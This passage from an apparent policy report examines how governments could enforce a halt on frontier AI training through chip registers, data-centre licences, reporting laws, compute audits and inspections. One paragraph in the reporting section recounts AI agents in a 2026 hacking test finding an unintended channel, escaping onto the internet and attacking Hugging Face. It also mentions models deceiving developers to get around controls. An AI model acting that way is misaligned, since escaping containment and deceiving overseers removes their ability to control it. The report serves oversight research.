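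### What a five percent gap would mean

Even a well-run register will have gaps. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, in which case investigators can't trace them through financial records or sales ledgers. Scher and colleagues think China likely has between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s, which would be 0.5 to 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

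Armed forces may also refuse to list their own data centres. Even if a state's military sites contain no large cluster, its rivals will want proof. Some small owners may never learn that they have to register, and others may fall below the cut-off.

A dormant obligation could make these gaps worse. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a treaty with a trigger gives them reason to expect one. Registering chips from the day the treaty is signed would make it harder to stockpile them unnoticed, because officials could ask about large purchases as they happened.

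Five percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under three days if they all worked together. But a single hidden site of that size is unlikely. At $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware would cost over $30 billion, and the computers would draw between 0.8 and 2.1 gigawatts. Electricity companies would probably notice the site, and it would probably be visible in satellite images.

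The same million chips would be much harder to find if they were spread across 20 sites of 50,000. Each site would need roughly 40 to 105 megawatts for its computers, around the size that Epoch AI often misses, and could reach 10^26 operations in two months. If the chips were split into 63,000 clusters of 16, it would be almost impossible to list them all, but no single cluster could reach even 10^24 operations in less than five years. The share of compute missing from a register therefore matters less than the size of the largest cluster that could be missing. A register that covers 95 percent of the world's chips but might omit a site of 50,000 is less useful for a halt than one that covers 90 percent and omits only small clusters.

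That conclusion depends on small clusters working separately. If developers learn to train the most advanced models across many of them, the total number of unrecorded chips will matter again. The cut-off would then have to be lowered, which would make the register larger.

A complete register also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, a complete register that received no updates would be missing 5 percent of the stock after about three weeks. Quarterly reports, as in the moratorium bill, would let the missing share reach 20 percent before each update, and annual reports, as in the EU scheme, would let it reach 60 percent. To keep it below 5 percent, sellers and operators would have to report new chips within about three weeks of delivery,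 for the whole period before a halt is triggered.

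## Licences for data centres

A register depends on owners reporting their chips, and in the first round of the EU's energy reporting scheme, nearly two-thirds of eligible operators did not report. A licensing requirement gives owners a stronger reason to come forward, because it makes it illegal to run a large data centre without permission. The state can bar electricity companies from connecting unlicensed sites and chip sellers from supplying them.

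A licence also lets the state impose duties years before any halt, when a company that wants to open a new site has good reason to accept them. One of those duties can be to obey a halt order. Refusing the order is then itself a breach, so officials can suspend the licence at once, without first having to find some other law that the operator has broken. The other duties have to ensure that somebody can switch off the chips, because suspending the licence doesn't do that.

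### Conditions that matter on activation

Each licensed site needs a named officer to receive halt orders, with deputies, so that someone with the authority to stop the chips can be reached at any hour. At a site like Abilene, where the owner and the user are different companies, an order sent to the wrong company could be delayed by a day. The million-chip cluster in the earlier example was 14 hours from finishing its run, so a day's delay would have let it finish.

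That officer needs a shutdown plan. It would list which customers' work runs on which chips, the order in which to stop it, and the services that have to move elsewhere first. It would also explain how to keep the backup generators from restoring power, and how to shed hundreds of megawatts of load without destabilising the grid. An operator can test the plan by shutting down one section of the site and timing it. The regulator can then compare the measured time with the longest delay acceptable in a halt.

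Operators should agree in advance to let inspectors in, so that nobody has to apply for a warrant. How soon inspectors can enter also depends on where the building is. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That is most of the 14 hours in the example, so for the first day officials would probably have to rely on the operator's word and whatever they can measure from a distance.

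Electricity use is the easiest thing to measure from a distance if the AI chips have their own meter. If they share one with ordinary servers, officials can't tell which machines have stopped. The MIRI draft calls for states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make the readings clearer. Separate circuits are probably much cheaper to include in a new building than to add to an old one, so they are worth requiring early.

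Customer identity checks matter once the first sites have shut down, because a developer with a saved model will look for chips to rent. An operator that already knows who its customers are, and who owns them, can turn that developer away.

The last condition is spare space, power and cabling for monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet. Data centres that open now will probably still be running when such equipment is ready, and inspectors could install it in the reserved space without rebuilding the site.

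### What a state can withhold

Licensing proposals differ in what an operator loses by refusing to comply. Under the MIRI draft, it would lose the right to keep its chips where they are. Clusters above a set threshold could operate only in facilities that the state had declared to a new international agency, and owners would have 120 days to move their chips there. If the agency still had too many sites to monitor, it could require states to move the chips into fewer facilities.

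The draft also tries to stop anyone from secretly moving chips out of these facilities. States would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that the agency could observe the move. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, which would prevent an owner from reporting chips as broken while running them elsewhere. The agency could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to help it distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

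Most AI compute is already in large buildings, so moving would mainly burden the owners of small clusters. A dormant obligation could exempt the smallest clusters until activation, because they train too slowly to matter in the first days. Consolidation is also risky, because a government that later left the treaty would already have its once-scattered chips in a few sites with the power and cooling to run them.

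Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes withholding new chips so that a company could accumulate enough compute for the most advanced training runs only if it submitted to oversight. At first it would notify the government of each large run. Later it would file a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval in advance, as rocket launches and some biological experiments do. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips. In one method Belfield describes, auditors send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with a secret run. Countries without certified regulation of this kind could not import the best chips.

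Companies badly want new chips, so the threat of losing their supply should persuade most of them to accept a licence. The threat is much less useful against a training run already under way, which needs no new chips. At the recent pace of growth, a leading company that lost its supply would have half the computing capacity of its biggest rival after seven months. That penalty is severe, but it would take effect far too slowly to stop a run that could finish within days.

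The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues would put part of the licence in the chip. Their plan combines hardware controls with tracking and legal rules, and they argue that it would fail if any of the three were missing. The hardware controls include caps on the number of operations, limits on which chips can work together, and offline licensing. An offline licence is a code that lets a chip run until the code expires, and the chip can check it without an internet connection.

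Al Ramiah and colleagues compare preventing violations to withholding tax from wages, and punishing them to recovering the remaining tax afterwards. A fine punishes illegal training after it has happened, whereas an offline licence lets the authority halt training by issuing no more codes.

How quickly that works depends on how long each code lasts. With 30-day codes, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that had just renewed could perform another 10^26 operations before it stopped. A cluster of a million could do the same on a three-day code. Codes for the largest sites would therefore have to last a day or less, but then a fault at the licensing office could switch off AI services across the country. The hardware isn't ready either, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, so for now a state would have to rely on licences that people enforce.

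### The American precedent

The United States has come closest to licensing data centres through its export law. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, can attach conditions. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, a standing approval for trusted data centres abroad. An approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and BIS would publish the site's name and location.

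Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS asked applicants about their current and potential customers, their security arrangements, and how much compute each use required. Operators had to allow on-site reviews and report twice a year on their chips, customers and compute use. Their own government also had to give assurances to the United States. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of an approval. It expected about ten applications.

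In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips. BIS would by default deny any export to China, Macau and 22 other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country had a default quota, which it could double by making security commitments.

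Data centre operators could build beyond those quotas if they got one of two approvals. A "universal" approval allowed a company from the United States or one of the 18 allies to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced AI chips in the allied group, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A "national" approval covered a single country and had a cap that rose each quarter.

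The conditions for operators appear in the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive of AI laws and policies. Several of them would be useful in a halt:

- A company with universal approval had to give BIS the address of a new data centre 180 days before the first chips arrived.
- If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.
- Operators had to count their chips by facility twice a year, keep records for five years, and cooperate with audits.
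- Each site needed a guard patrol, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site's security every year.

The 180-day notice would have told officials about a new site while it was still empty. Requiring approval for both owner and operator would have dealt with arrangements like the one at Abilene. The chip count even included a company's sites in the United States, though it was part of an export rule. But if chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, a count taken every six months would miss about 37 percent of the world's stock just before each update.

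The rule also contained something close to a selective halt. An approved operator needed permission from BIS to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with 10^26 operations or more at a site outside the United States and the 18 allies, but inference could continue. The operator had to keep logs of how customers used the site, but the rule didn't explain how BIS would detect falsified logs. The rule also dropped the 2024 requirement to report how each site was using its compute.

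The conditions still had large gaps as a means of enforcing a halt. They did not require operators to have a plan for stopping training on a government's order, to meter AI chips separately, or to set aside space for monitoring equipment. An operator that broke the rules could lose its approval, its export licences and its access to future chips, and could face other penalties under American law, but the conditions did not require it to switch off the chips it already had.

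BIS measured all its limits in total processing performance (TPP). The MIRI draft puts one H100 at 15,840 TPP, so dividing a limit by 15,840 gives the equivalent number of H100s. The last column assumes that the chips work together at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | 12 million | 760 | 10 years |
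| Diffusion Rule: yearly exemption for a small buyer | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5 years |
| Diffusion Rule: national approval, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10 weeks |
| Diffusion Rule: default quota for a country | 790 million | 50,000 | 8 weeks |
| Diffusion Rule: national approval, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

Operators never had to meet these conditions, which were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, with some of the security requirements following in January 2026. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The main reasons given in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

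The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the earlier rules remained in effect, which would include the 2024 authorisation. BIS also issued three guidance documents, on Huawei's chips, the use of American chips for Chinese AI models, and smuggling. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the guidance required companies to check more carefully where their technology was going. BIS promised a replacement rule but gave no date.

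Replacing the Diffusion Rule took 18 months. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the old one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips in third countries. Dille (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

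Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. Sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies from this requirement.

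The threshold is about 760 H100s, which is low enough that a data centre abroad will have to find out who owns even fairly small customers. That would help officials trace a developer during a halt. But this control depends on where the customer is based, not on what it is training, so an American developer could rent a hundred times as much in the same building without triggering it.

### Powers over sites at home

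Export law has a more basic limitation for a halt, because Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene are all in the United States. Two bills from 2026 would give the federal government some powers over such sites. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes further laws, including one that requires federal approval of AI products before release. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and nine colleagues introduced H.R. 9442, a House bill with the same title and stated purpose.

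Under S. 4214, the Secretary of Energy could check compliance by issuing subpoenas, demanding written answers and inspecting sites. The Secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance. Inspectors who had used these powers would already know the buildings when a halt began. But the powers cover construction and reporting, so the Secretary could not order an existing site to stop training. The threat to refuse permits would also be weak during the moratorium, because nobody could build then anyway.

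The ban on upgrades might help a halt more than the inspections would. The time available to stop a training run shrinks as sites grow, and a moratorium would prevent this at American sites while it lasted. Developers could still build abroad, although, to prevent this, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws.

### Buildings, developers or training runs

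A state could license the building, the company that trains the model, or each training run. A licence for the building binds its operator, who can switch off the chips, and it covers every customer, including developers unknown to officials. But the operator may not know what its customers are computing, and suspending the licence would stop every customer's work.

A developer's licence applies at every site the company uses, even if it moves a saved model to a rented cluster. It also gives officials a wealthy company to punish. But a developer that rents its chips may be unable to cut their power when the halt is triggered, and the licence has no effect on a developer that never applied for one.

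Approving each training run is the most precise option, because officials would know which runs were in progress and could withdraw approval from the dangerous ones. The workload looks manageable if the threshold for requiring approval is high, since Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt the largest runs, once or twice a year.

Deciding what counts as a run is difficult. The Diffusion Rule allowed operators to fine-tune a restricted model with up to 25 percent of the compute used in its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 2.5 × 10^25, or 250 times the MIRI draft's limit for further training. A developer could add dangerous abilities within that allowance. The MIRI draft also treats a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline, but a busy office could still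 approve runs by accident during an emergency.

For a duty to halt that has not yet been triggered, licensing the buildings should come first, because a blunt halt can work with little else. The most useful addition would be a duty to notify the government of large training runs, so that officials know which buildings to stop first. Full approval of each run can wait until inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

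### Large and small firms

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies from competition. Lawyers, security assessors and guards cost about the same for a small site as for a large one, so the expense falls hardest on the smallest licence holders. Belfield replies that a high compute threshold exempts small companies, and that companies above it can easily afford to comply.

Licensing data centres at the higher proposed thresholds would not stop anyone from starting a company in a garage. At the chip prices in the MIRI draft, a company would have to spend about $1.6 billion to reach the cut-off in S. 5616, a 2024 bill. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small buyers was lower, but it would still have covered purchases of up to about $53 million a year. Small firms that rent from licensed sites might pay slightly more, but they would share the cost with every other customer.

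The Diffusion Rule favoured some companies over others, mainly by nationality. A large American cloud company could get one approval for most of the world. A rival from India or Brazil needed a separate approval for each country, and in early 2025 each approval would have covered only about 40,000 H100s. That gave foreign governments a good reason to object. A high threshold would not have helped, because the rivals the rule held back were large companies too.

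Belfield's reply also weakens with time. If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the cut-off of 50,500 H100s in S. 5616 would have to drop to about 5,600 within two years to cover the same risk. At 2025 prices, that many chips cost about $175 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

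## Reporting duties and audited compute accounts

Developers know which data centres are being used to train dangerous models, and reporting duties require them to tell the government before a halt is triggered, when they have less reason to hide it. Officials can't get this information from a list of licensed data centres, even a complete one.

### What officials need on file

The most useful report is a notice before each large run, giving the developer, the site, the number of chips, the start date and the total compute planned. With those figures an official can estimate the run's progress without hearing from the developer again. For example, a run started ten days ago on 100,000 H100s would have used about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, assuming 40 percent of rated speed. Periodic reports can't replace the notice, because a run on the largest clusters could start and finish between two monthly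 reports.

Developers also have to report the compute used so far, since runs crash, restart and go on longer than planned. The total should include the compute used for any earlier model the run builds on. If a model has already taken 9 × 10^25 operations, further training on 100,000 H100s would bring the total past 10^26 in about three days, although the new run itself is small.

Capability results and incident reports help officials judge whether a model has met the trigger. They need to cover unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A regulator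 that learns about models only when they are released would have had no record of the research model.

Officials also need to know where a developer keeps its model weights, including the saved copies from which it could resume a run elsewhere.

### The laws in force or about to be

By January 2027, four laws will require frontier developers to report to a government. The EU AI Act's duties for large models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown (2025) sets out California's deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* sets out its fines. The other American entries come from the legal texts in New York State Assembly (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

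| Law | Training threshold | What the developer reports | Deadline | Maximum fine | Receiving office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model meets or will meet the threshold, with evidence; serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice; "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission's AI Office |
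| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California, plus a statement of the developer's identity, owners and contacts | 72 hours for incidents, 24 if lives are in imminent danger; statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
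| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | As in New York, but statement every year | As in New York | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the attorney general for incidents |

None of the four requires developers to disclose their clusters or to report regularly on runs in progress. The EU comes closest. It gives developers two weeks to file a notice after they learn that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins, so the notice can arrive during training. But 100,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about three days, so a developer could finish the run before filing and still meet the deadline. The notice covers the amount of compute but not the building that houses it. The requirement also applies only to models meant for the EU market, so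 a developer might argue that a model it keeps for its own use elsewhere is exempt.

The American laws concentrate on releases and accidents. In New York, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started. Its first public report on the model is due when it deploys the model. Before that, a large developer sends the state only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in that time.

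The incident reports are faster but narrow. New York and Illinois count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model that hurt nobody, even though officials planning a halt would want to know that a copy had escaped. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a similar limit in California. Lawyers could also dispute whether a case like the Hugging Face attack counts as an incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing for hacking, and it's unclear whether escaping from the test environment would count as deception.

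New York and Illinois require all frontier developers to report incidents, but both states reserve their main fines for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A research company with billions in funding and few customers could train a model above the threshold and face no such fine for failing to report an incident. For a large developer, the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. This adds up to roughly the price of one H100 each month, which is unlikely to deter a company that owns hundreds of thousands of them.

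Each disclosure statement must name three people, in order, who will answer questions from the government. These contacts could also receive a halt order, although the laws give them no authority to carry it out.

New York's office could ask for much more without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets it decide what goes in the disclosure statement and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring notice of large runs seems to fit, though a developer might challenge it in court. A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November it had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York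 Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A national authority ordering a halt would also have to collect reports from several states. New York and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, and Narayan suggests that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials would need to set up a way to receive these reports before the halt is triggered, or they would spend its first day requesting them from state offices.

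### The federal rule that BIS never finished

The United States nearly had a national system much better suited to a halt. In September 2024, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, BIS proposed a reporting rule for AI developers and cluster owners. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

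BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training activities, its security, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests, with 30 days to answer. The answers would have given officials almost everything they need on file, apart from a running count of compute used. The advance notice would also have made up for much of the slowness of quarterly reports, since a run planned in January would have appeared in January's filing even if it lasted only three days in March.

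The cluster threshold was less helpful because it would have left out the same large sites as S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill that later used the same threshold.

BIS estimated that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and it expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Answering the detailed questions well might have taken longer, but even several times as many hours would be a tiny burden for a company that could afford a training run that large.

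President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026), and BIS never finalised the rule. This shows how easily a government can lose a reporting system that rests on an executive order, even before anyone has used it.

The current federal arrangement is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for reviewing frontier models but let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model under the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Three months later the White House had not published the framework, and advocacy groups urged it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Federal officials may be learning much about what new models can do, but outsiders can't tell whether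 they are also learning where training runs are taking place.

### Accounting for all of a company's chips

A developer can evade a duty to report individual training runs by leaving one out. Compute accounts make that harder because the developer has to report what all its chips were doing, and an omitted run leaves some chip time unaccounted for.

Lifland (2026) proposes a system of this kind in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants leading AI companies to slow down. Companies would regularly report how much of their compute went to each type of work, such as AI research and development, safety research, and "external inference" (running models for customers). Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the figures to be public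 but doesn't consider that essential.

The auditors would have to verify that the chips they can see are doing what the company declared, and that the company isn't using any other chips. A company could cheat on the first check by labelling a prohibited training run as customer service, or on the second by carrying out the run in a building the auditors don't know about.

Lifland argues that almost every slowdown short of switching off the chips depends on both checks, including slowdowns whose rules don't mention compute. If a company needs approval before each training run, auditors have to know it isn't carrying out an unapproved run elsewhere. If it must wait before using a new model internally, they have to know it isn't already using that model for internal work. Even a rule that only requires safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents, could fail if the company turned the safeguards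 off on hidden chips. Such a rule also needs a fallback for companies that don't install the safeguards, usually a ban on some kind of training.

A dormant halt is a clear example of what Lifland calls conditional pacing, a slowdown that applies only if a condition is met. It therefore needs audited compute accounts unless it is a blunt halt.

The case is weaker for a halt that prohibits only the very largest runs. Those need huge clusters, so officials could watch perhaps a few dozen sites closely and ignore the rest of each company's computing, at least for the first weeks. Lifland argues that such a halt wouldn't slow AI much. Researchers could keep improving their software with small experiments and then use all the improvements at once when the halt ended, or rivals could steal them in the meantime. To prevent that build-up, a state would have to limit research computing in general,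 and officials couldn't tell from a list of large runs whether a company was complying. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Allocation is probably harder to verify than amount, because the categories of use are blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of the training run consists of inference. A company's engineers may spend all day using its chatbot to write research code, which looks like ordinary use. Lifland notes that a company could even do its AI research through the version it sells to customers and bring the results back inside. Regulators would have to define these categories well before a halt is triggered, since a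 developer could use any disputed category to argue that its run may continue.

### When the figures don't add up

Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100s in the register. Over a 30-day month they provide 15 million H100-days of computing, where one H100-day is one chip available for one day. The developer files this account:

| Entry | H100-days (millions) |
|---|---|
| AI research and development, including training | 4.8 |
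| Safety research | 0.6 |
| External inference | 7.2 |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.9 |
| **Total declared** | **13.5** |
| Registered capacity | 15.0 |
| **Unexplained** | **1.5** |

The missing tenth is equivalent to 50,000 chips running all month. At 40 percent of rated speed, they could have performed about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

There may be an innocent explanation. If 100,000 of the chips arrived halfway through the month, the developer had 1.5 million fewer H100-days than the register implies, and delivery records would show the late arrival. If all the chips were there from the start, the auditors could check the electricity meters. At a site as efficient as Abilene, 50,000 busy chips would add about 40 megawatts to the reading. Job logs from the software that assigns work to the chips would narrow the possibilities further.

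A careful cheat could make its accounts balance by adding the missing 1.5 million H100-days to external inference, which would bring the total to exactly 15 million. To catch this, auditors would have to compare the inference entry with customer traffic and bills, or with what the machines were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud companies already have access to most of the non-confidential data needed to work out whether a job is training or inference. Where a separate company owns the chips, as at Abilene, its data would give auditors an independent record to check against the developer's accounts. Google owns many of the chips it uses, so at its own sites there may be no independent company to provide such a record.

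The accounts would also balance if the developer had 50,000 more chips at an unregistered site. No check of the declared figures would reveal those chips, so an audit is only as complete as the register it relies on.

The same percentage error can hide more computing at a larger company. If auditors could verify the accounts for OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents only to within 5 percent, they might miss the work of 85,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 34 days. With a 1 percent margin, the missed chips would need about 170 days to do the same work. A margin of error that would satisfy a financial auditor may therefore be too large for the largest developers' compute accounts.

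Monthly accounts would come too late to detect a short training run before it ends. Their main use on the day of activation is to show officials which sites were doing research and which were serving customers, so they can close the research sites first and keep more services running for the public.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Independent evaluators working inside a company could learn about a new training run long before it appeared in any report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops to monitor safety practices. Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not others joined. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great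 idea and said OpenAI would follow.

Evaluators embedded in a company would be well placed to notice when its compute accounts left out a training run that was common knowledge among staff. For a halt, it also matters whether they may tell the government. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might know which cluster to stop but be unable to say so. A state relying on embedded evaluators would have to give them the legal right, and preferably the duty, to report certain facts directly to officials. It would also have to stop companies from revoking the evaluators' access when relations deteriorated.

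President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), its main provisions are internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

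Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

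These auditors will examine safety controls, but the Accord doesn't require them to count chips or trace how they are used. Illinois's yearly audits have a similar gap, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check whether a large developer has published and followed its own safety framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement significant because California and New York don't require independent audits. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required them from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law does not.

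Still, audit firms will soon have staff who know the companies, have signed the security agreements and understand how the models are built. Adding compute accounts to their work would be much quicker than recruiting compute auditors from scratch during an emergency. January's talks on control standards would be a good time to add them, if the companies agreed.

### Voluntary reports after activation

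While nobody expects a halt, a developer that reports voluntarily looks responsible and may get a say in how regulators write the rules. As a halt approaches, the same report could stop a training run worth billions of dollars. A company that discloses a worrying test result might trigger the halt, and if the halt covers only models with known dangerous capabilities, competitors that kept quiet could continue training.

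The company could keep officials uninformed without lying. It could postpone a test, choose an easier one, classify a disputed job as inference, or let the evaluators' contract run out. If the reporting is voluntary, all of this may be legal. Officials might correctly treat a sudden stop in reports as a warning, but they still wouldn't know which building to send people to.

Voluntary reports are therefore most useful in the years before a halt, when they can establish how a developer normally uses its computing capacity. The developer in the example used 32 percent of its capacity for research and development. If it had reported similar figures for a year and then declared 10 percent in the month of a public warning, auditors would know to start by examining the drop. A company that expected a halt could start misreporting earlier, but it would have to keep its false figures consistent with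 electricity bills and the cloud companies' records for months.

Some developers may have a reason to be candid even then. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, and a company that is willing to stop if its rivals stop will want proof that they have. Verified accounts could provide that proof, but the company needs them from the competitor least willing to stop, which is also the least likely to volunteer them. A state would have to make the accounts compulsory for every developer before the trigger, even if the companies that asked for a slowdown would have filed anyway.

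A legal reporting duty gives employees who know that a report is false a definite violation to expose. Current laws only partly protect employees who do so. Illinois's special whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who noticed an unlisted training run would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law. The Act doesn't require compute accounts, so omitting the run from a voluntary account would not in itself violate the Act.

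## Inspectors and monitoring equipment

Compute accounts show what a developer's chips were doing before the halt, but after it is activated, somebody has to visit each site to find out what the chips are doing.

### An inspection after activation

Inspectors start by checking for missing chips, because any that have left the building could be training a model somewhere else. They pick positions in the server racks at random and compare the serial numbers there with the site's entry in the register. They don't need to check every chip, because if a share m of the chips is missing, a random sample of n positions has a chance of 1 − (1 − m)^n of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 300 positions gives a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1 percent of the chips are missing, and 59 positions give the same chance if 5 percent are missing.

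The team also compares the building with its plans to find any room that isn't on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows this step from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. The paper, written mostly at the research organisation RAND, covers how one state could check another's large-scale AI computing.

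Inspectors next read the power meters. At a site as efficient as the one in Abilene, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 80 megawatts for computing. If the operator has switched them off, the meter on the AI circuits should read close to zero, and 5,000 chips still running would add about 4 megawatts. Inspectors also have to look for cables and backup generators that bypass the meter, because it doesn't measure power supplied that way. Network traffic provides a second check, since servers in a training cluster constantly exchange data until they are switched off.

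Those readings are enough to confirm a blunt halt. Under a selective halt, inspectors also have to compare each working cluster's activity with what its operator has declared.

Before leaving, the team puts tamper-evident seals on the halted racks and installs cameras and sensors. The operator will worry that this equipment could spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator take apart a random sample of the devices. They also suggest having inspectors read the logs on site under supervision, as the IAEA does, so that no device has to transmit data out of the building.

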